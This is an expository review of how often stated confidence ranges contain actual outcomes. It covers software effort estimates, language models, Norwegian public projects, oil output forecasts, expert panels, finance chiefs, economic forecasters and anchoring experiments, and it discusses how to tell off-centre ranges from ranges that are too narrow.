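Software developers seldom get feedback of that kind, since they may never look at an estimate again after finishing the task. When Jørgensen and colleagues began their work, they found only one earlier study of ranges for software effort, meaning the hours of work a task takes. Connolly and Dean (1997) had asked student programmers for 98% ranges on tasks that took less than a week, and the actual hours fell inside the range only 60% of the time. After the students were trained in how to set the two limits, the hit rate rose to about 70%.

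Small student exercises may be a poor guide to paid work, so Jørgensen and colleagues looked for company projects whose ranges they could check. They examined more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% had used ranges for individual activities, but only three of these had logged actual hours under the same breakdown of work as the estimates, and even then some hours had to be split or combined. Nearly all the projects that used ranges therefore had no way to check how accurate they were.

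#### Study A: 49 company activities and 195 student activities

The three company projects took about 400, 500 and 1,800 hours and had usable ranges for 12, 18 and 19 activities, respectively. The developers gave a minimum and a maximum for each activity, which the project leader sometimes adjusted. They had no formal confidence level, only the understanding that an outcome outside the range should be very unlikely. The ranges contained the actual outcome for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities, or 16 of 49 overall, so misses were far more common than "very unlikely" implies.

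Some of the misses may come from faulty records. The estimates for whole projects were only 6% to 15% off, and activities missed on both sides of their ranges, slightly more often below the minimum than above the maximum. People sometimes booking hours to the wrong activity would produce this pattern, since each mistake makes two ranges miss but leaves the total correct. So would honest estimating errors that cancel out. The records would have to be very poor to explain a hit rate of one in three, though with only three projects the exact figure means little.

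Thirteen teams of three to five computer science students at the University of Oslo each ran a project for about three months. They gave 90% ranges for the hours each activity would take, then logged the actual hours. Across 195 activities, the average hit rate was 62%. Team hit rates ranged from 40% to 100%, but only three teams were above 75%.

The students did better than the professionals partly because they gave wider ranges. Jørgensen and colleagues measured width relative to the most likely value, so a range of 8 to 12 hours around an estimate of 10 has a width of 0.4. The students' ranges averaged 1.1 and the professionals' 0.5. The students had learned about overconfidence in their course, while project managers showed little awareness of it in interviews. Professionals may also have felt pressure to give narrow ranges to look competent, a possibility the same researchers tested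 in a separate experiment.

In these projects, wider ranges did not indicate which activities were riskiest. Ranges that contained the outcome were no wider than those that missed it, with median widths of 0.51 and 0.54 in the companies. This could also happen if every range were too narrow by the same factor, which a planner could correct by multiplying all the widths by that factor. But then activities with wider ranges should have had larger errors, and Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant correlation between width and error in any project. The multiplication would also give ranges that few managers would accept. To contain about 90% of the outcomes, one company's ranges would have needed an average width of about 3.0 instead of 0.35.

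#### Study B: twenty professionals and one project

In the second study, twenty software professionals in Norway estimated a project that their company had already completed, though none of them knew it. They worked in five teams, each with an engagement manager (who deals with customers and contracts), a project manager, a user interaction designer and a software developer. Each person first read the customer's specification and, without consulting the others, wrote down a most likely value and a 90% range for the total hours.

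The project had taken about 2,400 hours. The company originally estimated 1,240, and the twenty professionals' most likely values averaged 1,088 and varied from 220 to 2,286. Only two of the twenty ranges contained the actual figure, and the other eighteen were too low. The highest maximum from the five developers was 1,200 hours.

All twenty ranges concern the same outcome, so this 10% hit rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The project leader reported no exceptional problems, but a second project might have given a quite different hit rate.

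Both hits came from engagement managers, who knew the least about programming, while the project managers and developers had none. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the developers had split the work into much more detailed task lists and probably left some tasks out. Less technical people were more likely to think of the project as a whole and compare it with others. Omitted tasks would also explain why the misses in Study A, which covered only listed activities, fell on both sides of the ranges, while those in Study B were all in the same direction.

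Each team then discussed its estimates and agreed on a common range, and two of the five team ranges contained the actual figure. The improvement came from higher estimates, since the average most likely value rose to 1,548 hours while the ranges stayed about as wide as before. One of the two successful teams had set its range at 50% above and below its most likely value.

#### Study C: from 50% to 99%

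Interviews after the first two studies suggested that people had given little thought to the stated probability. Some described their minimum and maximum as absolute limits, others as "almost certain". In the third study, 105 students in an introductory programming course estimated the hours they would need for one task and gave a range. The researchers divided the students into four groups, which differed only in the confidence level requested.

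| Level asked for | Students | Median width given | Width needed if the 50% group was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes a bell curve. Students asked to be 99% sure gave ranges no wider than those asked to be 50% sure. No one carried out the task, so there are no hit rates, but the widths alone show that at least three of the four groups must have been miscalibrated.

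Jørgensen and colleagues warn against concluding that people cannot tell 50% confidence from 99% confidence. Each student saw only one level, and someone asked for both would probably make the 99% range wider, as Budescu and Du's participants did to some extent. But practical estimation is usually more like Study C, since a form or manager typically asks for one range at one level. A planner who gets a "99% range" from one developer and a "75% range" from another therefore has little reason to treat the first as safer.

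### Language models

Researchers have recently given language models the same kind of test, and the results mostly resemble those for people. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time, and the hit rate hardly changed as the stated level rose from 90% to 99.8%. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, and the models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about future quantities and found hit rates of 61.5% to 79.1% for their 90% ranges. Results for the newest models are mixed. Leban, Saarinen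 and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, asked twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to estimate causal effects from data, and their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Three quarters of the ranges that missed were well centred but too narrow. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that the 80% ranges of five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, contained 74.7% to 82.9% of the results of new economics papers, while the older GPT-5.1 reached 65.3%. Unlike in the software projects, wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. The better calibration may be partly due to the instructions, which told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling error, and to the 80% level, which depends less on the extreme tails.

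The table lists the main results for people and models. A dash means that later papers quote the hit rate without the number of ranges it is based on.

| Stated level | Hit rate | Number of ranges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 54% | 880 | Alpert and Raiffa, quiz |
| 90% | under 45% | – | Klayman and colleagues, quiz with random questions |
| 90% | about 40% | 5,160 | McKenzie and colleagues, quiz |
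| 98% | 60% | – | Connolly and Dean, student programming tasks |
| 90% | 62% | 195 | Jørgensen and colleagues, student projects |
| None ("very unlikely" to miss) | 33% | 49 | Jørgensen and colleagues, company projects |
| 90% | 10% | 20, all for one project | Jørgensen and colleagues, software professionals |
| 99% | about 65% | 500 per model | Epstein and colleagues, small language models |
| 95% | 9–44% | up to 400 per model | Hobor and colleagues, eleven language models |
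| 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1,000 per model | Qin and Andriushchenko, eleven language models |
| 80% | 65.3–82.9% | 862 to 1,459 per model | Vivalt, six language models |

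## How often ranges contain the outcome in large projects, engineering and economics

How often companies' and governments' ranges contain the outcome varies widely. The costs of Norwegian state projects have come close to matching the probabilities that planners gave, but only about a third of the 80% ranges that oil companies gave for output, and that finance chiefs gave for the stock market, contained the outcome. These records also make it possible to tell ranges with a shifted centre from ranges that are too narrow. In the Norwegian software study, all eighteen ranges that missed were too low, which indicates a shifted centre, whereas ranges that are too narrow miss on both sides.

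### Telling a shifted centre from too little width

Ranges that are off-centre and ranges that are too narrow can have the same hit rate. If errors follow a bell curve, 80% ranges of the right width but centred one standard deviation too low contain the outcome 60% of the time, with 39% of outcomes above them and 1% below. Well-centred ranges that are two-thirds of the right width also contain the outcome about 60% of the time.

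Widening a range does not correct a shifted centre. Making the low ranges 44% wider would raise their hit rate to 80%, but nearly all the misses would still lie above them and the P50 would be as wrong as before.

Real records often mix the two faults. If a record includes the share of outcomes below two of the stated fractiles, a bell curve gives a rough estimate of each. Let *z*(*p*) be the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(85%) is 1.04. Suppose a forecaster states the fractiles *p*₁ and *p*₂, and shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the outcomes fall below them. Then

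$$s = \frac{z(p_2) - z(p_1)}{z(f_2) - z(f_1)}, \qquad m = z(p_1) - s\,z(f_1)$$

The stretch, *s*, is the factor by which the ranges were too narrow. The shift, *m*, is the distance from the stated centre to the true one, in stated standard deviations. A calibrated forecaster has a stretch of 1 and a shift of 0.

### Norwegian state projects

After a wave of cost overruns in the 1990s, Norway began requiring outside reviews of its largest public projects in 2000. The current rules, in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), cover investments above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. Planners estimate the base cost and analyse the risks to produce a distribution of the total cost. The agency that runs the project normally gets the P50 as its target. Parliament normally approves a budget at the P85, minus a "reduction list" of cuts the project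 could make if costs rise. Outside consultants check the estimate before parliament votes.

*State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that 41% of 94 projects cost less than their P50, and that projects cost 4.4% more than their P50 on average. The approved budgets were larger than the P50s, and 74% of projects cost less than budgeted. Across all projects, the final cost averaged 4.8% below budget. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) also found that about three in four of its 111 projects stayed under budget.

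A calibrated planner's shares would be 50% and 85%. The actual shares imply a stretch of about 1.2 and a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation towards higher costs. Both faults are small, and chance could explain some of them, since a calibrated planner would see 41% or less of projects come in below the P50 about 6% of the time. The budgets are also somewhat below the P85 because of the reduction list, so a few projects that overran their budgets probably stayed within their P85. The average overrun of 4.4% does not show that the P50 was too low, since a few large overruns can pull the average above the median.

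Jørgensen, Welde and Halkjelsvik (2021), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates*, similarly found that the P50 estimates for 69 projects were accurate and unbiased and the ranges reasonably well calibrated. But the widths of the ranges did not show which projects were more uncertain. A good overall hit rate can hide this. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 5% in half of all projects and 20% in the other half, and planners give every project a range of 17% on either side. The range contains nearly every cost in the first group and 60% of those in the second, which makes 80% overall. Parliament could trust such ranges for the whole portfolio but could not use them to identify the riskier projects.

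#### Why these estimates did better

One reason is that planners make these estimates late, when the design is normally complete. Andersen and colleagues (2016) followed 12 Norwegian projects from their earliest phases and found that costs rose by 350% on average between the first estimate and the approved budget, many times more than they rose afterwards. The hit rates above exclude that earlier increase. *In search of success* (Welde, 2025) lists cost growth before the funding decision among the system's remaining problems.

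Outside review probably helped too, but its effect is hard to isolate because Norway's road authority had adopted probabilistic cost estimates in the mid-1990s, before the reviews began. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, found that the reviews reduced overruns on road projects without making the authorities' own estimates more accurate. The authorities began to overestimate costs systematically, while the outside consultants were more accurate. Part of the improvement on roads therefore came from raising the central estimate, which reduces overruns even without a better understanding of the projects. Welde puts the price of the reviews at less than 0.2% of project cost.

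A third reason is that managers can cut a project to fit its budget. If costs rise, they can leave out items on the reduction list to keep the final cost inside the range. A range that contains the final cost may therefore reflect good management as much as good forecasting.

The record also covers only finished projects. In early 2025 Welde listed four large projects with cost growth of 19%, 37%, 41% and 84%, the last for a life sciences building. If those figures are final and refer to the approved budgets, adding the four to the 111 finished projects would change the average from 5% under budget to about 3% under, and raise the share over budget by only two or three percentage points.

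The same 111 projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both cost and time targets. The ministry's rules set fractiles for cost but require only a description of the uncertainty in the timeline. This fits the idea that planners do better on numbers that somebody defines and checks. Efforts to stay within budget may also have caused some of the delay.

### NASA's 70% commitments

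Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to set the baselines of major projects at a 70% joint confidence level, which means a 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the completion date. To reach that level, cost and schedule would each need a probability of about 84% if they were independent, but only 70% if they always went wrong together, so the calculation depends on how closely planners think delays and overruns are linked.

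If NASA's estimates were calibrated, it would miss three of every ten such commitments. Even a long record could not show whether the estimates were too low or the ranges too narrow, because each commitment is a single upper limit. Suppose that 40% of projects exceeded a cost limit that should have held in 70% of cases. The planners could have centred their estimates about a quarter of a standard deviation too low, or they could have centred them correctly while costs varied twice as much as they thought. Checking the P50 as well, as the Norwegian researchers did, would distinguish these explanations.

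A P70 also doesn't show how late the other 30% of projects will be. In 2014 NASA committed, at a joint confidence level of 70%, to the first flight of its new Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, by November 2018. The rocket flew in November 2022. Missing a P70 date is weak evidence against the estimate, but the work took nearly twice as long as the estimate allowed. If planners had also published a P95, a delay this long would be strong evidence against it.

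### Oil output from new fields

When oil companies in Norway decide to develop a field, they have to send the authorities low, mean and high forecasts of its output for each year. Companies base investments on these forecasts, and most of the fields cost around a billion dollars or more. The low and high forecasts should be the P10 and P90, as the studies below label them. The Norwegian authorities and parts of the oil industry reverse these labels, using P10 for the high estimate and P90 for the low one.

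Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, in *Production Forecasting* (2020), compared these forecasts with actual output in the first four years of 32 fields that companies decided to develop between 1995 and 2017. Output was below the P10 in 19 fields, between the P10 and P90 in 10, and above the P90 in 3. It was below the P50 in 27 fields. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, enlarged the set to 71 fields, 66 of which had at least four calendar years of output.

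| | Below P10 | Inside P10–P90 | Above P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Bratvold and colleagues, 32 fields | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Nesvold and Bratvold, 66 fields after four years | about 40% | about 50% | about 10% |

The difference between the two studies may come partly from how Bratvold and colleagues added up the years. They added the variances of the yearly forecasts as if the years were independent, though a reservoir that produces less than forecast in one year is likely to do so in the others. If all four years vary together, the range for the total should be up to twice as wide as this method makes it, so some of the apparent overprecision may come from the method. Nesvold and Bratvold mostly used the companies' own forecasts of cumulative output, which avoids the problem. They also recovered fields that the first study had discarded because of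 data errors.

Some low and high forecasts may not have been meant as P10 and P90, because the early guidelines did not define them and companies interpreted the later guidelines differently. On the other hand, both studies remove the effect of delays by aligning forecasts with the year production actually started. Bratvold and colleagues put the average delay at 202 days, about a fifth of the planned development time, so an investor who expected a given output by a given date would have seen even worse results.

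#### Moving the ranges and stretching them

In the first study, the shares of outcomes below the P10 and the P90 imply that the ranges needed to be about 2.4 times as wide and 1.8 forecast standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, moving the ranges down without widening them would raise the hit rate only from 31% to about 40%. Widening them without moving them would raise it to about 68%, and doing both would raise it to 80%.

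Nesvold and Bratvold tested the first correction on the data by lowering every forecast in proportion to the average shortfall, which was around 20% in the early years. The share of outcomes outside the range barely changed, because fewer fields fell below the P10 but about as many more rose above the P90. The ranges were much narrower than the spread of outcomes, so they would have covered only part of it wherever they were placed.

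They then estimated what a calibrated forecast would look like. For the second to fifth years, its mean would be 0.7 to 0.9 times the companies' original mean, its low end about 0.3 times that mean, and its high end 1.1 to 1.3 times. The companies' own P10 was too high by a factor of more than two by the fifth year, while their P90 was roughly right from the third year to the sixth. This happens when a forecast is both too high and too narrow. Moving the forecast down lowers both ends, while widening it lowers the low end further and raises the high end again. Checking only the high end would therefore make the companies look calibrated.

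The companies' ranges also added little information beyond their mean forecasts. Nesvold and Bratvold built one correction from the companies' mean alone and another that also used their P10 and P90, and the two performed almost identically. As with software activities and Norwegian state projects, the widths of the ranges did little to separate the more certain cases from the less certain ones.

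#### Why the fault persisted

Neither study found any improvement over more than two decades, although the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. Weather forecasters, by contrast, improved steadily over the same years. Bratvold and colleagues found no sign that larger fields had less biased forecasts. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, a study of 71 fields, tested measurable features such as reservoir complexity and the oil price and found that they did not explain the bias.

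Bratvold and colleagues found that, allowing for a delay of up to three years, forecasts were more optimistic after low oil prices, when a project needs higher output to look profitable. They suspect that some companies inflated forecasts to win approval. The evidence is weak because they compared a smoothed curve of forecast errors with about twenty yearly prices, and two slowly changing series can easily move together by chance. If they are right, the extra optimism may not reflect what the forecasters believed, and training in probability would not remove it.

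The same industry did better on costs. Oilfield Technology's *Majority of Norwegian continental shelf projects completed within budget, according to report* covers 66 offshore projects from 2007 to 2018, most of which kept their costs within the estimates in their development plans. A company can simplify a platform to save money, but it can't change the amount of oil in the rock. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* found that companies also overstated the resources they expected from exploration wells drilled between 1998 and 2007, another outcome they could not control.

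### Engineers and expert panels

In the best-known test of engineers' ranges, Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976, *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*) asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how much higher an embankment on soft clay could be built before the ground gave way. Each gave a best estimate and a 50% range. The builders then added soil until the embankment failed, and none of the seven ranges contained the height they had added.

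One unusual feature of the clay could have misled all seven engineers, so their result is weaker evidence of miscalibration than seven independent errors would be. If the errors were independent, calibrated engineers would all miss in only one of 128 such tests. The twenty software estimates have the same weakness because they were all for a single project.

The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues have collected a much broader record. They ask panels of experts about unknown quantities in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and public health. Each expert also answers roughly ten questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The experts usually give a P5, a P50 and a P95, and the analysts count how many true values fall below the P5, between the P5 and P50, between the P50 and P95, and above the P95. For a calibrated expert, these shares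 would on average be 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The expert's score is the probability that a calibrated person would be at least this far from those shares by chance.

This score falls when ranges are off-centre as well as when they are too narrow. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions and get six hits, where a calibrated expert would expect nine. The first has two true values below the P5, three in each of the middle groups and two above the P95, which gives a score of about 0.10. The second has none below the P5, two in the lower middle group, four in the upper middle group and four above the P95, which gives a score of about 0.006. Their 90% ranges have the same hit rate, but the second expert's misses are all on one side, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

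Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 of these panels with 320 experts. About 70% of the experts scored below 0.05, a conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is calibrated, and half scored below 0.005. Scoring above the threshold is not strong evidence of calibration, since the first expert in the example does so with a hit rate of only 60%. Still, the experts who passed show that some specialists can give reasonable ranges in their own field, and analysts can use the scores to give those experts more weight.

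### The costs of energy technologies

Of these cases, forecasts of what a technology will cost in ten or more years are the most similar to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because both look far ahead and the outcomes depend on how much the whole world invests. Experts' ranges for technology costs have done poorly, and most of the errors have been in one direction.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared earlier expert forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also produced the forecasts that simple statistical models would have made at various earlier dates. Some of these models assume that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and others that they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

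The models' P5 to P95 ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both experts and models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, and the models' ranges did better mainly because they were wide enough to include the actual cost anyway. A forecaster who expects an estimate to be off, but doesn't know in which direction, can only allow for this by widening the range.

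The six results are not independent, since solar panels and wind turbines both benefited from government support and from a worldwide rise in investment.

In a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts, the median forecast was a 24% to 30% fall in the cost of wind energy by 2030, depending on the type of turbine. The experts saw a 10% chance that it would fall by more than about 40%. Wiser, Rand and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*, 2021). Costs had fallen far faster than the first panel expected. The second panel forecast costs for 2050 that were about half as high as the first panel's forecasts, partly because costs were already much lower by then.

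Five years were too few to score the ranges for 2030, but the size of the revision already showed that the first panel's centre was wrong. After 2021, higher interest rates and material prices raised the cost of offshore wind, and developers cancelled several large projects. Lowering all wind forecasts further to correct for the panel's error could therefore have made the offshore ones worse. A shift estimated over one period can be a poor guide to the next, especially when a few common causes produced it. Widening the ranges carries less of this risk, because a wider range helps whether the outcome is above or below the forecast.

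The direction of error in central estimates also differs between fields. Planners of large projects tend to underestimate costs, while energy experts overestimated them. A correction to the central estimate therefore has to come from forecasts of the same kind, but ranges have been too narrow in almost every field.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Forecasts of stock returns are a rare case in which the central estimates were right and nearly all the error was in the width of the ranges. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a quarterly survey of chief financial officers, most of them at American companies. The officers gave their expected return for the S&P 500 index of large US companies over the next year, along with a P10 and a P90, so each answer was a three-point estimate with an 80% range.

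Over ten years the researchers collected more than 13,300 such estimates, and the actual return fell inside the range 36% of the time. If returns followed a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return as often as intended. The finance chiefs lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and their ranges contained the return least often in those periods. Those with the narrowest ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for returns on their own firms' investments, and their firms invested and borrowed more.

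The 13,300 estimates cover only about ten separate annual returns, including the crash of 2008 and the recovery of 2009. The hit rate could have been much higher in a calmer decade.

The widths of the ranges are stronger evidence, because they can be compared with a long history of stock returns. Annual returns on large US stocks have had a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points since the 1920s, which implies an 80% range about 50 points wide. Finance chiefs could have looked this up, so a much narrower range is hard to defend unless they had reason to expect the coming year to be unusually predictable.

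*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) uses 14,800 forecasts over twelve years from finance chiefs who answered the survey repeatedly. Their expected returns showed no systematic bias. They gave considerably wider ranges after a return fell outside their previous one, but the ranges remained too narrow. The researchers attribute this to the same overconfidence that made the ranges narrow at the start, because people who are very sure of their initial view treat one surprise as weak evidence against it. Feedback is also slow, with only one outcome a year.

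### Professional economic forecasters

Professional economic forecasters have left the longest record. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, they give probabilities rather than ranges. The form divides possible values of inflation or growth into bins, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%, and forecasters assign a probability to each, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

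Giordani and Söderlind (2003), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, turned these probabilities into ranges, using forecasts of inflation about a year ahead made between 1969 and 2001. At three confidence levels, the ranges contained actual inflation much less often than the stated probabilities implied.

*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) examined 16,559 forecasts. The forecasters gave the bin they thought most likely an average probability of 53%, but the outcome fell in that bin only 23% of the time. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so the main fault was again that they were too narrow. As a rough calculation, if each bin is one percentage point wide and the forecaster's best guess is in the middle of the most likely bin, a 53% probability corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 points, while a 23% success rate corresponds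 to 1.7 points, about two and a half times as much.

That figure depends on the bins, and the Philadelphia Fed has changed their widths over the years. In a 2026 paper, Knüppel and Pavlova used a 2014 change to show that measured uncertainty depends on bin width. When the widths changed, measured uncertainty about inflation shifted significantly, although true uncertainty stayed practically constant. Most studies of the survey do not adjust for this. Some forecasters' apparent overconfidence, or its apparent rise and fall over time, may therefore come from the questionnaire.

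Results also depend on how far ahead the forecasters were looking. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro's analysis of the survey from 1982 to 2022. Forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but they were overconfident beyond a year. A study that pools all horizons, or counts only whether the outcome fell in one narrow bin, can miss this difference.

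The New York Fed's economists also found that forecasters could tell uncertain times from calm ones at horizons up to a year, but not at longer ones (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). An unusually wide distribution at a short horizon therefore gives useful information about the coming months. At two or three years, the width of a distribution gave little indication of how large the error would be, so multiplying every width by the same factor would still leave the forecasts too narrow in some periods and too wide in others.

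## Whether the middle value pulls the ends inward

Ranges have been too narrow in almost every field with records of them, and the best-known explanation is that people start from a best guess and move too little in either direction. If that is right, asking for the ends first, or not asking for a middle value at all, could produce better ranges. But in most experiments, people who write down their own best guess first give ranges about as good as other people's, and sometimes better. A number from someone else is a greater risk, because it can shift the whole range.

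### The anchoring claim

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called the tendency to start from one number and adjust too little away from it anchoring. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% for people who saw a 10 and 45% for those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

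People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is too little time to finish the multiplication, so the students had to do a few steps and guess the rest. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in rising order, starting 1 × 2 × 3, and 2,250 among those who saw them in falling order, starting 8 × 7 × 6, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

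Tversky and Kahneman thought that the same thing happens with ranges. Someone who is asked for the P90 of a stock index starts with a best estimate and adjusts it upward. If the adjustment is too small, the P90 is too low, and the P10 is too high for the same reason. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, quote an imagined example from a 1974 paper by Slovic, Kunreuther and White, in which someone estimates how many foreign cars the United States imported in 1968. He reasons from the population to the number of cars, then to yearly sales, then to the foreign share, and arrives at 900,000. For a 98% range he adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand, which gives only about 600,000 to 1.2 million, even though any step could be wrong by a large factor.

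If people set the ends too close together because they start from a best guess, then asking them to write down that guess first should narrow the range, which experimenters can test. A weaker version of the claim is that everyone forms a silent guess anyway, so writing it down changes nothing. Under either version, writing down the guess should not improve the range.

### Tversky and Kahneman's own test

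Tversky and Kahneman supported the claim by comparing two groups on 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. The first group gave either a P10 or a P90 for each quantity. The second group received the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each value exceeded the true one. The second group would have given odds of 9 to 1 if it had agreed with the first, but its median answer was 3 to 1.

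The first group's values were not extreme enough, since outcomes to which it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. Block and Harper calculate that an 80% range with such values as its ends would have contained the truth 52% of the time. The second group's values were too extreme. It gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so its 32% ranges would have contained the truth 48% of the time.

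Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the first group had anchored on its best guesses, and the second on even odds or on the values in the question. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in either group wrote down a best guess. The second group's mean answer was too cautious, but its median answer was close to calibrated: median odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 25%, almost exactly the observed 26%. Researchers have since developed the second group's task, judging a given value or range, into a separate method.

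### Block and Harper's six experiments

Block and Harper pointed out that nobody had directly tested whether a person's own best guess causes narrow ranges. To set a baseline, their first experiment asked a hundred psychology students for 50% ranges for twelve quantities, which were either familiar, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, or unfamiliar, such as the area of Singapore. The ranges contained the truth 49% of the time for familiar quantities and 29% for unfamiliar ones. A printed warning against overconfidence raised the rate for unfamiliar quantities to 38%.

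Experiments 2 to 4 kept the 50% ranges and varied the middle value. Some people gave only a low and a high value, while others first wrote down their own best guess. A further group saw another participant's best guess, with instructions that they could use or ignore it. Experiments 5 and 6 asked for 90% ranges on ten unfamiliar quantities. In Experiment 5, some people had to make a best guess and keep it in mind without writing it down.

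The table gives the hit rates for unfamiliar quantities, one for each experiment that included the condition. The groups had 19 to 40 members.

| Middle value | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| None requested | 34.6%, 35.0% | 34.5%, 34.8% |
| Own guess, kept in mind | – | 35.0% |
| Own guess, written down | 46.1%, 41.7%, 46.7% | 43.8%, 45.2% |
| Another person's guess | 26.8%, 32.9% | 30.8% |

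Writing down one's own guess raised the hit rate by about ten points at both confidence levels, which contradicts both versions of the anchoring claim. For familiar quantities, the hit rate of the 50% ranges also rose, from about 49% to 56%, though these ranges were already close to calibrated.

Keeping a guess in mind had no effect. Block and Harper suggest this may be because people asked only for a range silently make a guess too. The first half of Tversky and Kahneman's claim, that people start from a best guess, may therefore be correct even though writing the guess down doesn't make their ranges worse.

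The 90% ranges improved because they were wider. In Experiment 5, people who wrote down a guess gave high ends that averaged 5.6 times their low ends, compared with 3.9 times for people who gave only a range. Their centres were not significantly more accurate. In the 50% experiments, the ranges were slightly wider and slightly better centred, but neither change was significant alone. People's guesses were about twice the low end and their high ends about twice the guess, so they seem to have multiplied and divided rather than added and subtracted a fixed amount as in the car example.

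#### Guesses from another participant

Seeing another person's guess moved people's answers. The centre of the range correlated with the supplied number at about 0.4 in Experiments 3 and 4 and 0.53 in Experiment 6. When Block and Harper paired people at random with numbers they had never seen, the correlation was close to zero. People given someone else's guess had lower hit rates than people who wrote their own, but not significantly lower than people with no middle value. With 20 to 25 people in each group, a drop of several points could easily have gone undetected. Block and Harper note that some narrowing may be reasonable, because another person's estimate is evidence.

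They explain the difference by saying that producing a number makes people realise how little they know. In Experiment 6, half of the participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10, just before giving the range. The average rating was 4.3 with no middle value, 3.5 after writing a guess and 5.1 after reading someone else's guess, although this last group knew no more about the subject than the others.

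The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that awareness of ignorance is the whole explanation. People who rated their ability gave wider ranges, but their hit rate stayed at 34% without a written guess and was only 40% with one, a gain of about five points instead of ten. If awareness were the whole explanation, the rating alone should have raised the hit rate. The groups are too small to settle this.

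Even the better 90% ranges, those from people who wrote down a guess, had a hit rate below 46%, which is no better than usual in quizzes. The 90% ranges in these experiments contained the true value no more often than the 50% ranges, a result like that of the programming students who gave equally wide ranges at every confidence level. Anchoring could explain this, because people who move outward from a silent guess and stop at the first value that seems plausible will stop in the same place whatever confidence level they are asked for.

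### Separate questions for each end

Soll and Klayman (2004) changed the question while keeping its logical content the same. They used three formats:

- **One range.** The person gives a low and a high value and is 80% sure that the truth lies between them.
- **Two fractiles.** The person gives a value that they are 90% sure the truth is above, and then a value that they are 90% sure it is below.
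- **Three fractiles.** The person answers the same two questions and also gives a median.

Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same ends in every format, but the single range contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% when the two fractiles were elicited separately.

On a bell curve, an 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations on each side of its centre. A hit rate of 39% corresponds to ends only 0.51 standard deviations out, which is 40% of the correct distance. The 57% hit rate when each end was asked about separately corresponds to 0.79. If the centres were equally accurate, asking separately made the ranges about 55% wider, but they still needed to be about 60% wider than that to be calibrated. Random error in placing the ends explains part of the shortfall, but Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was ranges that were too narrow for what people knew.

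Ranges built from three fractiles contained the truth more often than single ranges. In Soll and Klayman's third experiment, the hit rate did not depend on whether people gave the median before, between or after the ends.

This result is hard to explain by simple anchoring, in which the median should pull the ends inward, most strongly when people give it first. If people silently made a guess in every format, asking for it would add nothing, which would explain why the order made no difference. But it would not explain why the same people give a much wider range when asked two questions instead of one.

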